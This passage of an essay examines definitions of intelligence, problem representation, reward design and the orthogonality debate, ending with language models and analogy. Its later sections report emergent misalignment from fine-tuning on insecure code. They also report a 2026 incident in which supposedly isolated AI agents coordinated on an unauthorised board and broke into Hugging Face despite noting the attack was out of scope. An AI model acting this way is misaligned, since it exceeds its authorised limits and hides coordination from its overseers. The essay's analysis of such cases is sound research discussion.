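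Both definitions still try to summarise an agent's performance across many tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such summary must be arbitrary. One would have to divide the possible tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, and combine the results. For any formula, another equally plausible one would give the same system a very different score. They ask, for example, whether recognising objects in a cluttered room belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of human cognition, but including it would require deciding how much weight to give it relative to the puzzles.

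They expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any human would make. A high IQ test score is therefore weaker evidence about a language model's abilities than about a person's. In people, such scores may go along with a wider set of abilities, but that connection isn't guaranteed in a machine. By the same reasoning, one absurd mistake doesn't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that humans lack it.

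Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They reject adding up the results into a single number, but not the idea behind the optimisation models.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a deeper division between realists and pluralists. Realists believe in a single, universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees, and Oldenburg and colleagues place Legg, Hutter and Chollet on this side. Pluralists believe in many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of body and environment. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well where there are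 few landmarks. In a forest, following landmarks works better. Realists say that both methods approximately solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, while pluralists reply that only an outside observer would describe the two tasks as the same problem.

The two sides also interpret the same test results differently. When GPT-4 did well across many subjects in 2023, some researchers saw an early form of general intelligence. Pluralists could attribute the scores to statistical patterns in a large body of text covering every subject. More such scores won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the scores measure.

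Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralism counts any strategy that succeeds in its own surroundings as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly avoid this problem, because on their account an agent that can achieve only a few goals in one kind of place has a less general intelligence.

We can sometimes compare agents without choosing weights. Suppose a third agent in the toy case, C, earned 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. It does at least as well as B in every environment and better in two, so it ranks above B whatever the weights. Bennett proposes a comparison of this kind, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. But such comparisons leave many pairs unranked, including A and C, since A is better in the first environment and C is better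 in the other two.

The method also requires a limited list of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that if we include every computable environment, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any way of behaving, some environment gives less reward for every departure from it. People who compare agents must therefore decide which environments matter to them. If agents that do well in one of those environments usually do well in the rest, almost any weighting of the environments will rank the agents similarly, and a single number will summarise their abilities reasonably well. But if their abilities are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect of AI systems, the ranking will depend mostly on the weights.

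## Does optimisation explain where goals and problem descriptions come from?

Optimisation models start from a problem that somebody has already set up, and critics object that much of intelligence lies in setting up the problem. Hofstadter and his colleagues made a similar complaint about programs that receive ready-made descriptions, but the objection to optimisation is broader because it applies to any account that begins with a set of options and a way to score them.

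Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 theory treats problem solving as search through a "problem space". *Problem Solving* (Öllinger and Goel, 2010) describes a problem space as a set of possible states, operators that turn one state into another, an evaluation function that estimates whether a step has brought the solver closer to the goal, and strategies for choosing steps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the solver moves three discs from the left-hand peg to the right-hand one, using the middle peg as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. These rules supply both the states, which are the 27 legal arrangements, and the operators, which are the legal moves.

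Other puzzles leave more to the solver. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, describe a closed cupboard containing three light bulbs, with three switches outside. The solver can use the switches freely but may open the door only once, and must then say which switch controls which bulb. Someone who thinks of each bulb as simply on or off can't succeed, because at least two of the three will look the same under any setting. The solution is to leave the first switch on for some minutes, turn it off, turn on the second and open the door. The warm unlit bulb belongs to the first switch. Searching through the eight switch settings wouldn't reveal this solution, because describing the bulbs only as on or off leaves out their temperature.

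### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring ones. If we cut off two diagonally opposite corners, 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

Covering the damaged board seems possible, since it has 62 squares and 31 dominoes cover exactly that many. The complete board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways, so it is natural to suppose that the damaged board can be covered in at least one. Someone who looks for a covering by placing dominoes will keep ending up with two uncovered squares that don't touch, and each failure rules out only one arrangement.

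The colours of the squares show that the task is impossible. Removing two opposite corners takes away two squares of the same colour, say black, and leaves 32 white squares and 30 black ones. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The same argument works for a 100-by-100 board, although a search through arrangements would take vastly longer.

Batchelder and Alexander state the puzzle without mentioning colours, so the solver has to think of colouring the squares. In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1999) used the puzzle to illustrate his definition of a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent from the problem statement and the general knowledge surrounding it. He deliberately defined the creativity of the solution rather than of the solver, so a program could find a creative solution too.

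Unlike the light-bulb puzzle, the chessboard puzzle has clear states (the arrangements of dominoes) and a clear operator (placing another domino). A problem can therefore be well defined and still need a better description. In the lecture notes *Thinking and Reasoning Lecture 2*, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses the chessboard to argue that formulating a problem well is the main way people avoid combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply too fast to check.

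A defender of optimisation could point out that a good algorithm doesn't need the colours. If we treat the squares as points in a network and link the neighbouring ones, a standard method for pairing points quickly shows that they can't all be paired. But this also depends on redescribing the puzzle, as a network instead of a board to fill, and a person usually has to do that before running the algorithm.

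### Searching for a better description

In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people four versions of the puzzle, with the squares blank, coloured in the usual way, labelled "black" and "pink", or labelled "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved it about twice as fast as people with the blank one and needed fewer hints. The other two groups came in between. The bread-and-butter labels presumably helped because they are unusual on a board and obviously form a pair, whereas people take the colours of a chessboard for granted.

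Kaplan and Simon concluded that people first search for a way to place the dominoes and, when this keeps failing, search for another representation of the problem. Noticing what stays the same across attempts can guide the second search. For example, whenever an attempt leaves only two squares uncovered, they are the same colour. Kaplan and Simon's account treats insight as a kind of search. *What makes an insight problem?* cites the work as an exception to the general failure of such theories to explain insight.

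Experience can make a useful description easier to find. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts did better on the puzzle but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. This fits Kaplan and Simon's account, since the colours matter constantly in chess and the experts had less searching to do. The weaker feeling suggests that sudden insight isn't essential to finding the right description. A psychology textbook from Macmillan likewise notes that apparently sudden solutions may come from gradual unconscious work.

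*AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) describes an earlier program that shows what this kind of search can and can't explain. The program modelled Duncker's candle problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. In Duncker's experiment, everyone solved the problem when the tacks lay beside the box, but only 43% did when the tacks were inside it. Kaplan's program was a network of units for the objects, their possible uses and combinations of these. Related units excited one another, rival units inhibited one another, and the most active combination became the program's next idea.

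| Labels on the picture | Ideas before the program solved it | People who solved it in a separate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Every object, including the box | 4 | 100% |
| None | 10 | 85% |
| Only the tacks | Stuck after 11 | 77% |

The program had no special mechanism for insight, but it had difficulty with the same versions as people did. However, Kaplan had given it one unit for "box of tacks" and separate units for "box" and "tacks", so it had the useful description from the start. The model helps explain why people overlook a description they could easily use, but not how they come up with a new one.

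The same difficulty applies to searching among representations in general, because that search needs its own options and some way of telling which look promising. One answer is that people borrow descriptions from problems they have solved before. Batchelder and Alexander describe a worm eating its way through a 3×3×3 cheese made of 27 small cubes. It starts at a corner, always moves to a neighbouring cube and wants to eat every cube, finishing with the middle one. Someone who remembers the chessboard may think of colouring the cubes alternately, with the corners black. This gives 14 black cubes and 13 white ones, so a worm that eats all 27 must start and finish on black. The middle cube is white, so the worm can't finish there, wherever it starts. The analogy supplies the description, but somebody still had to think of using the colouring in the earlier problem.

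### Choosing what is good enough

Simon also doubted that people usually look for the best option. In the 1950s he introduced the term "satisficing" for setting a standard, called an aspiration level, and taking the first option that meets it. With James March, he compared this to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than for the sharpest one.

Suppose someone selling a flat receives one offer a week and can't go back to one she has refused. With a standard of £200,000, she would refuse offers of £185,000 and £192,000 and accept the next one, of £204,000, without waiting for a better one. She might lower her standard if no good offers came for months, or raise it for the next sale if they came easily. She doesn't need to know all the offers in advance or assign each a utility.

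Some economists reply that this is just optimisation that takes the cost of searching into account. Suppose the offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between £180,000 and £220,000, and each week of waiting costs £800. If the seller has an offer of R thousand pounds, she can expect to gain

(220 − R)² / 80

thousand pounds by waiting one more week, before subtracting the cost of the wait. This equals 0.8 when R is 212, so her best policy is to accept the first offer of at least £212,000. The optimal rule has the same form as satisficing.

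The difference is where the standard comes from. To calculate £212,000, the seller has to know the range of offers, their probabilities and the cost of waiting. If she doesn't, she has to decide how much time to spend finding them out, then how much time to spend on that decision, and so on. Simon's seller avoids this regress by starting with a rough figure that she hasn't proved to be best. Satisficing answers part of the objection, because it lets an agent choose sensibly without a full list of options, but it doesn't explain why the seller thought of selling the flat instead of letting it.

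### Can a search decide what is relevant?

Some critics think computation can never close the remaining gap. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a chess program's, the rules fix everything that can happen. Living things inhabit a large world, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and the number of features that might matter has no definite limit. An organism must turn its situation into a manageable problem before it can reason about it, a process the paper calls relevance realisation.

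What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Single-celled paramecia and porpoises both live in water. A paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness, but it needs a streamlined body and flippers. A list of water's properties wouldn't tell us which ones matter to which organism.

One objection to formal search is that it leads to a regress. A program that searches for what is relevant needs a list of features to consider and a score for how relevant each one is, but drawing up the list already requires judging what might be relevant. Jaeger and colleagues add that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities it perceives all depend on one another and change together. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture this process, and that cognition is therefore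 not fundamentally computation.

The regress can end without another search. A newborn turns towards faces because of an evolved tendency, without first deciding that faces matter. An engineer can also give a program initial tendencies, which learning can then alter. Mutual dependence doesn't prevent computation either. If x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, each number depends on the other, but a program that starts both at zero and keeps recalculating them will approach the solution, x = y = 2.

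Jaeger and colleagues could respond that x and y are fixed in advance, whereas an organism can acquire new kinds of goal and action. They say that algorithms can't solve problems that their rules don't encode, "explicitly or implicitly". But "implicitly" makes this claim very weak. In one sense, a programming language's fixed set of instructions already implicitly contains every program that anyone could write with it, including programs nobody has imagined. In the same sense, one could say that all the thoughts a person can have are implicit in the workings of the brain.

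They also accept that an algorithm can approximately simulate cognitive processes, but object to treating the simulation as real cognition. If the approximation were good enough, however, a machine could pick out what mattered as well as an animal does, and their argument would then be about what cognition is rather than what machines can achieve. We need experiments to find out whether a program can cope with situations its makers didn't foresee, because the distinction between small and large worlds doesn't settle that question.

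### Rewarding novelty

Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance realisation to evolution, in which different strategies compete and none is best everywhere. Computer scientists have used artificial evolution to study search without a score for progress. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots through a maze. The usual method gives the most offspring to the robots that finish closest to the exit, while novelty search gives the most to those that finish furthest from where others have ended up.

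If the three nearest end points of other robots are 1, 2 and 3 metres from where a robot stops, its novelty score is the average distance, 2. A robot that stops in a distant corner, with the nearest three 10, 11 and 12 metres away, scores 11, even if the corner is far from the exit. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours and kept an archive of earlier end points, so places stopped being novel once robots had visited them.

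In a medium-difficulty maze, novelty search found the exit after testing about 18,000 robots on average, compared with about 56,000 when closeness to the exit was rewarded. In a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, rewarding closeness in 3, and selecting robots at random in 4.

The hard maze contained dead ends close to the exit. Robots that entered them scored well, but to get any further, their descendants would have had to first move away from the exit, which lowered their score. People make a similar mistake in the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution starts by moving the smallest disc to the right-hand peg, but Öllinger and Goel report that most people avoid this move because the largest disc has to go there first.

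Novelty search doesn't always work. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could wander into endless empty space, where every end point was new. Novelty search then rarely found the exit and did not reliably beat the usual method.

Novelty can be called an objective in the sense that the program calculates a score for each robot and favours the highest, so it performs run-time search. But the ranking of robots is not fixed, since a robot that scores well at first will score badly once others have done the same. We could give the whole population a fixed objective, such as spreading out over the maze, but this would describe the overall effect and not what the program compares. The experiments refute the idea that the best way to reach a goal is always to reward whatever seems to bring it closer.

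Lehman and Stanley's search still relied on human judgements of relevance. They chose to measure where each robot stopped. If they had measured how often it turned its wheels, the program could have collected thousands of new ways of spinning on the spot. They also defined what counted as finding the exit, so that the program would stop when a robot found it.

### Keeping variety and a score

Recent systems that search for computer programs combine both ideas. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a program, then runs the results and scores them automatically. Its store of programs draws on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind. Suppose a short program scores 90, another short one 88 and a long one 70. A search that kept the two highest scorers would discard the long program,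 but MAP-Elites, if it sorted by length, would keep it and drop the second short one. The long program may contain an idea that leads to a better program later.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system from the company Sakana AI, rejects suggestions that are too similar to programs it already has, to avoid testing them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that keeps training its language model during the search. The system builds mainly on promising earlier solutions but gives some preference to those it has rarely tried.

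These systems weaken the claim that optimisation can only choose from options somebody has listed. Nobody had listed the 48-step method, although the programming language could express it. But the language models had learned from a lot of human writing about programs and mathematics, and people still chose the problem and wrote the test. The approach works best when a computer can check an answer quickly. It is harder to apply to a question such as how a city should treat its homeless people, where much of the disagreement is about what a good answer would be.

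### A task that no reward can express

Even someone who knows exactly what they want may be unable to express it as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's present state and action.

The following example has the same structure as one of their simplest cases. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a left or a right button in each. Its task is to press the same button in both rooms, no matter which. Suppose pressing left earns a reward of a in the first room and c in the second, while pressing right earns b in the first and d in the second.

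| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Reward for both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | a + c |
| Right | Right | Yes | b + d |
| Left | Right | No | a + d |
| Right | Left | No | b + c |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger total. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make the robot prefer both acceptable policies to both unacceptable ones. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it reduces c and d by the same factor in every row.

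The task becomes easy to express if we add a light that shows which button the robot pressed last. The robot can then earn 1 for pressing the same button again and 0 otherwise. The problem was that the original description of the robot's situation left out something the reward needed, not that a single number is too simple to represent the task. Abel's co-authors included Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, who also worked on "Reward is enough". The two papers are compatible, because an agent's state can include its history. But someone, or some learning process, has to work out which parts of the history to include.

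### The kitchen robot

*Reward is enough* claims that a kitchen robot could acquire perception, memory, language and social skills by maximising cleanliness. In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov replies that the robot might instead destroy the crockery, the pets and the family to prevent any further mess. The designer could penalise such behaviour, but would have to anticipate it, and might have to revise the penalties when a parakeet or a toddler joined the household. He concludes that abilities attributed to the reward depend partly on the designer's intelligence.

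This is a good objection to the view that a simple reward can replace an understanding of what people want. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an agent with a suitable reward would develop many abilities, because a robot that murdered the family would also need perception and planning.

His main argument is that real agents face advantages and disadvantages that have no common unit. A web-building spider senses vibration very well but sees poorly. Better eyes might help it catch more prey, but they would also take resources to maintain, and whether they would be worthwhile depends on where and how the spider lives. For an artificial agent, he argues, somebody has to decide how to weigh such things, so the agent is solving a specially formulated problem and not just maximising reward.

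A defender could answer that natural selection does have a common unit, the number of surviving offspring, and that its effects differ between environments. Glukhov rejects this as an account of evolution because many genetic changes make no difference to an organism's success, and organisms keep altering the conditions in which they and others live. He is right that evolution has no goal. But we can still describe selection as if it were optimising, and this can help explain the spider's eyes without explaining every change in its genes.

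He also distinguishes optimisation from invention. Suppose we send a message several times, each copy fails 10% of the time, and we assign a penalty of 100 to an undetected error and 1 to each copy. On his approximate formula, the average penalty is 100 × 0.1 + 1 = 11 for one copy, 100 × 0.1² + 2 = 3 for two and 3.1 for three, so two are best. Adjusting the number of copies will never produce a block code, which adds a few digits calculated from the message so that the receiver can correct errors. To correct any single error when sending four binary digits, we need 12 digits if we send the message three times, but only seven if we use a block code.

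Glukhov claims that no agent trained to maximise a single reward could reinvent block codes, however complex it was, but his example shows only that a search confined to the number of copies can't find them. A search through possible coding programs could, and AlphaEvolve's result suggests that such searches can produce what we would call an invention if a person had made it. His distinction still identifies an important point, that the invention depends on moving to a larger space of options.

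### Goals without a designer

People give a robot its reward, which leaves open where people and animals get their own goals. Hofstadter traces the direction of thought to favourite concepts and the discomfort of clashing ideas. Jaeger and colleagues start with the need to stay alive. An organism must keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else wants. They argue that a machine has only the purposes its makers impose on it, and that without goals of its own it never faces the problem of deciding what is relevant.

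This is a plausible explanation of where hunger and fear come from. It explains less about why someone would go on hunger strike or take up the violin at sixty. It also doesn't show that a goal must come from within to make things relevant. A guide dog, for example, learns its job from a trainer but still has to notice kerbs and traffic.

An earlier process of optimisation can explain some goals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested many reward functions on simulated animals and judged each by how much the animals ate in their lifetimes. In one version, boxes contained no food for the first half of the animals' lives. Animals rewarded for opening boxes as well as for eating ate more, because they had already learned to open boxes by the time the food appeared. Opening boxes had become rewarding in itself, although the experimenters judged the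 reward functions only by how much the animals ate.

The experimenters still chose eating as the measure of success. In nature nobody makes that choice, because organisms that fail to reproduce leave no descendants. Natural selection can therefore explain why some creatures enjoy music or puzzles without supposing that anyone intended it. But the new violinist can't use it to decide whether to practise Bach or folk tunes, or what would count as playing well enough.

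## Can intelligence be separated from the goals it serves?

People's intelligence and many of their goals evolved together. Melanie Mitchell, who developed Copycat as Hofstadter's student, doubts that anyone could build a highly intelligent machine and then give it whatever goal they liked. She mainly criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI system that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and uses up all the Earth's resources doing it.

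### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Mitchell quotes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 column for Quanta Magazine. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so "more or less any final goal" could in principle go with "more or less any level of intelligence". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it can buy.

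This is a claim about which agents could exist, not about which ones people are likely to build. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. An agent too simple to understand a theorem couldn't want to prove it, and an agent whose main goal was to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is also not a claim that engineers could install any goal they chose, or that intelligent machines will be dangerous. Bostrom reaches the second conclusion by adding the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals will seek survival, self-improvement and resources whenever these help them achieve those goals.

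The thesis is easy to accept for some programs. In an agent that maximises expected utility, one can replace the utilities without changing the probabilities. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence also separates it from goals. According to *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay that criticises loose talk about superintelligence, he takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding means to an end, which excludes the ends themselves. But a definition can't show that this capacity could reach a high level without particular goals, and Mitchell doubts that it could.

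### Mitchell's objection

Mitchell argues in the column that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert a goal. In humans, intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

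In an essay for *Science*, Mitchell (2024) adds that people's goals come from innate needs and from the society around them. She thinks the ability to understand and learn from others probably does more for a person's success than individual "optimization power". She also argues that greater intelligence helps people understand what others intend and foresee the effects of their own actions, and so change how they act.

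These points bear on different claims.

| Mitchell's point | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| In every intelligence we know of, abilities and values are bound together | Mainly likelihood, since all the known cases evolved |
| Goals develop through needs and culture | Whether engineers could insert a goal of their choice |
| Intelligence can't be measured on a single scale | Possibility, because "any level of intelligence" may have no clear meaning |
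| More intelligence brings more insight into other people's intentions | Likelihood, if the agent cares about those intentions |
| Hardly any human goal would lead someone to take over the universe, a point she takes from Katja Grace | Likelihood |

The point about scales is the most direct challenge to the thesis as Bostrom words it. He could restate the thesis without referring to levels of intelligence, by saying that more or less any set of abilities could go with more or less any final goal. This version probably needs more exceptions, since some abilities may depend on caring about certain things. A person who had never enjoyed music, for example, might find it hard to become a great composer. But a dangerous agent might need only to be good at science, planning and persuasion, so the exceptions would have to be very widespread to rule one out.

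Her remarks about human development support a different conclusion, that an intelligent agent must have some goals. Jaeger and colleagues similarly argued that nothing is relevant to an organism without goals. If they are right, the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals and waits for instructions may well be incoherent. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require such a superintelligence. It would still be true if every intelligent agent had goals from the start, as long as those goals could have been almost anything.

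Equally intelligent people can have different goals. One brilliant chemist may look for a cure and another for a better poison. But no one is known to have cared only about paper clips, so the variety of human goals supports only a modest version of the thesis.

Grace's point is stronger against the paper-clip story. Someone who wants 1,000 paper clips can buy them and stop, and most human goals have a similar stopping point. The story works only if the goal has no stopping point, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Taking over the universe also seems absurd as a step towards a human goal partly because no human could do it, so the comparison with humans is weaker evidence about an agent that could.

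### Would a machine with its own goals be safer?

Some researchers who expect machines to form their own goals find this reassuring. Bowen Xu (2024), a doctoral student who translated the *Science* essay into Chinese and wrote a reply to it, argues that a generally intelligent system should have many goals whose meaning it learns from experience. Like people, it may have conflicting goals and has limited resources for pursuing them. Xu concludes that the paper-clip example doesn't apply to such a system.

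*Bounded Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar view but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that general intelligence requires self-motivation, autonomy and lifelong learning, and that these inevitably make a machine capable of dangerous behaviour. This seems right, since some people become criminals despite a human upbringing. A machine with several goals would not become obsessed with making paper clips, but its goals could still be harmful.

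Eric Drexler, who writes about the future of AI, rejects the starting point. In *The Resource Frame* (revised 2026), he argues that people expect intelligent systems to pursue their own goals and protect themselves because the only intelligent systems they have known are alive. He thinks this expectation is mistaken because AI systems develop differently. In an online discussion of an earlier paper by Mitchell, *Why AI is harder than we think*, one participant argues similarly that even if the body plays a crucial part in human emotion, it doesn't follow that an agent without a body can't develop emotions.

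Mitchell's statements in 2026 make her argument from human psychology harder to apply to machines. In an interview for *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), she describes AI as an alien kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people. If she is right, the way human goals develop is a weaker guide to how a machine's goals will develop. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she is agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, although she thinks a body makes learning more efficient.

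She also says in the Quanta interview that she never dreamed AI could get this far by training on huge amounts of human language and images. Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, and only afterwards train it to behave as a helpful assistant. The text comes from human culture, so the model has already learned a great deal about what people value by the time the later training appears to give it a goal. That training may work only because of what the model has already learned. The success of language models is therefore evidence that intelligence doesn't need a human childhood, but it isn't evidence that intelligence can do without culture.

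### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Mitchell debated Stuart Russell, who defines intelligence in terms of achieving objectives, on the Munk Debates podcast. The motion was that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the episode, she argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant even when their instructions were incomplete. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task, on her argument, would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down in advance everything that people consider good.

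The commentary suggests that Russell and Mitchell used "intelligent" to mean different things. Russell meant the ability to influence the future in the service of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. This is partly right, but Mitchell's argument is less about wording than this suggests, because common sense is an ability, and a machine that lacked it would make mistakes in pursuing its own goals too. Her argument fails instead because knowing what someone wants doesn't make an agent want it.

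Suppose an office robot has to fetch coffee. Waiting in the queue takes 5 minutes and pushing in takes 2. The robot thinks there is a 99% chance that its owner would object to its pushing in, and a 1% chance that she would object to its waiting. If its objective is only to minimise the time, it will push in, because her objections don't count. If an objection counts as much as a 10-minute delay, pushing in is equivalent to an expected 2 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9 minutes and waiting to 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.1 minutes, so the robot will wait, even though it understands its owner no better than it did with the first objective.

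Mitchell could reply that the example assumes what she denies, since it treats the robot's knowledge as separate from its objective. Perhaps people learn to understand one another partly because they care about one another. Even so, they can later understand someone without caring about them, as a successful fraudster understands what the victim wants. A reader of the commentary gives a gentler example of a person who learns that their parents hoped they would want something else, but keeps their own desires anyway.

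Some failures do come from a lack of understanding. Mitchell's column describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the machine learned to drive backwards. It did not understand what he wanted, so it lacked common sense as Mitchell means it.

One proposed remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes people and infers their preferences instead of receiving a fixed objective. Researchers have also taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Mitchell doubts that such methods will soon capture ideas like kindness or truthfulness. People usually want an assistant to tell the truth, for example, but sometimes want it to protect someone's privacy instead. Even a perfect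 account of people's preferences would affect the machine's behaviour only if its designers had also made it act on them.

### Does changing one habit change the rest?

Experiments on language models allow a more direct test of whether one can change a system's values separately from its intelligence. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to those questions.

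In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model's other answers stayed normal, so the flaws in the code alone can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the model treated the original examples as cases of something more general, such as an assistant that harms its users.

This supports Mitchell's doubts about inserting goals. The researchers trained a model in one narrow habit, and its conduct changed broadly in ways they hadn't intended. The result suggests that a model's values are linked to one another and to its concept of what kind of assistant it is.

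The retrained model could still write programs and hold a conversation, so much of its ability survived the change in its conduct, as one would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. The result therefore doesn't show that values are entangled with intelligence. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage in a model of this kind. The retrained model also didn't behave badly all the time, since most of its answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the size of the effect varied between models.

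### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

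The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, quotes from the agents' reasoning log. In one entry, an agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "outside intended scope", but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as reasons to continue. This is close to the case that Mitchell and Russell disagreed about, because the entry correctly described a limit the developers had intended and the agents still went past it.

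The log doesn't reliably show why they did so, because a language model's written reasoning may leave out whatever produced its behaviour, and one entry can't show why 700 agents acted. Some months before the incident, Mitchell complained to Riley about people who call AI systems "devious" or "scheming". Neither word is needed here, because the argument requires only that the system represented the limit in its reasoning and went ahead anyway.

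Mitchell could also deny that the agents were truly intelligent. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she describes how AI systems do very well on some problems and fail on others that seem similar. The agents may have been excellent at breaking into computers and poor at judging what mattered to the people who had set the task. If so, a machine can be dangerous without being intelligent in her sense, and her argument doesn't show that we are safe from it.

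The incident is much weaker evidence for the full orthogonality thesis. It shows that a skilled hacker can disregard a limit, which human hackers had already shown. It doesn't show that the agents had a fixed final goal, or that a far more capable system could have any goal at all. METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they were pursuing a goal that nobody had deliberately given them, which fits Mitchell's view of where goals come from better than the paper-clip story.

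Acemoglu blames the training, arguing that developers reward models according to imperfect measures, such as user approval and the number of tasks completed, and that this encourages cheating and flattery. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the Social Europe version of his column, he recommends using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined areas such as legal work.

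Developers could test part of this by training two copies of a model on the same difficult tasks and penalising only one for exceeding its authority. If the penalised copy learned to respect limits in unfamiliar situations and solved the permitted tasks as well as the other copy, that skill would not depend on disregarding limits. If learning to respect limits always made the copy less capable, that would be some evidence that skill and disregard for limits are hard to separate, at least with this kind of training.

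## Do language models make analogies as people do?

Large language models provide evidence that Hofstadter and his critics lacked when they argued over Copycat. The models are trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), not to make analogies, and nobody gives them rules for mapping or a list of concepts that can slip. If they can still solve unfamiliar analogies, then optimisation during training can produce at least the outward results of analogy-making.

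The text used to train language models contains many analogies. A model can correctly continue "a hand is to a glove as a foot is to a" either because it has learned the relation or because it has memorised the sentence. Much of the argument about these models is over which explains their success.

### GPT-3 on the psychologists' tests

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They invented one of their four tests, the digit matrices, so that it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. The solver fills the empty corner of a three-by-three grid, as in Raven's Progressive Matrices but with numbers instead of shapes. If the rows are 1 3 5, 2 4 6 and 3 5 ?, the answer is 7, because the numbers go up by two along each row.

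| Test | Number of people | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | 40 | Better (odds of a right answer 1.88 times as high) |
| Letter strings | 57 | Better (1.76 times as high) |
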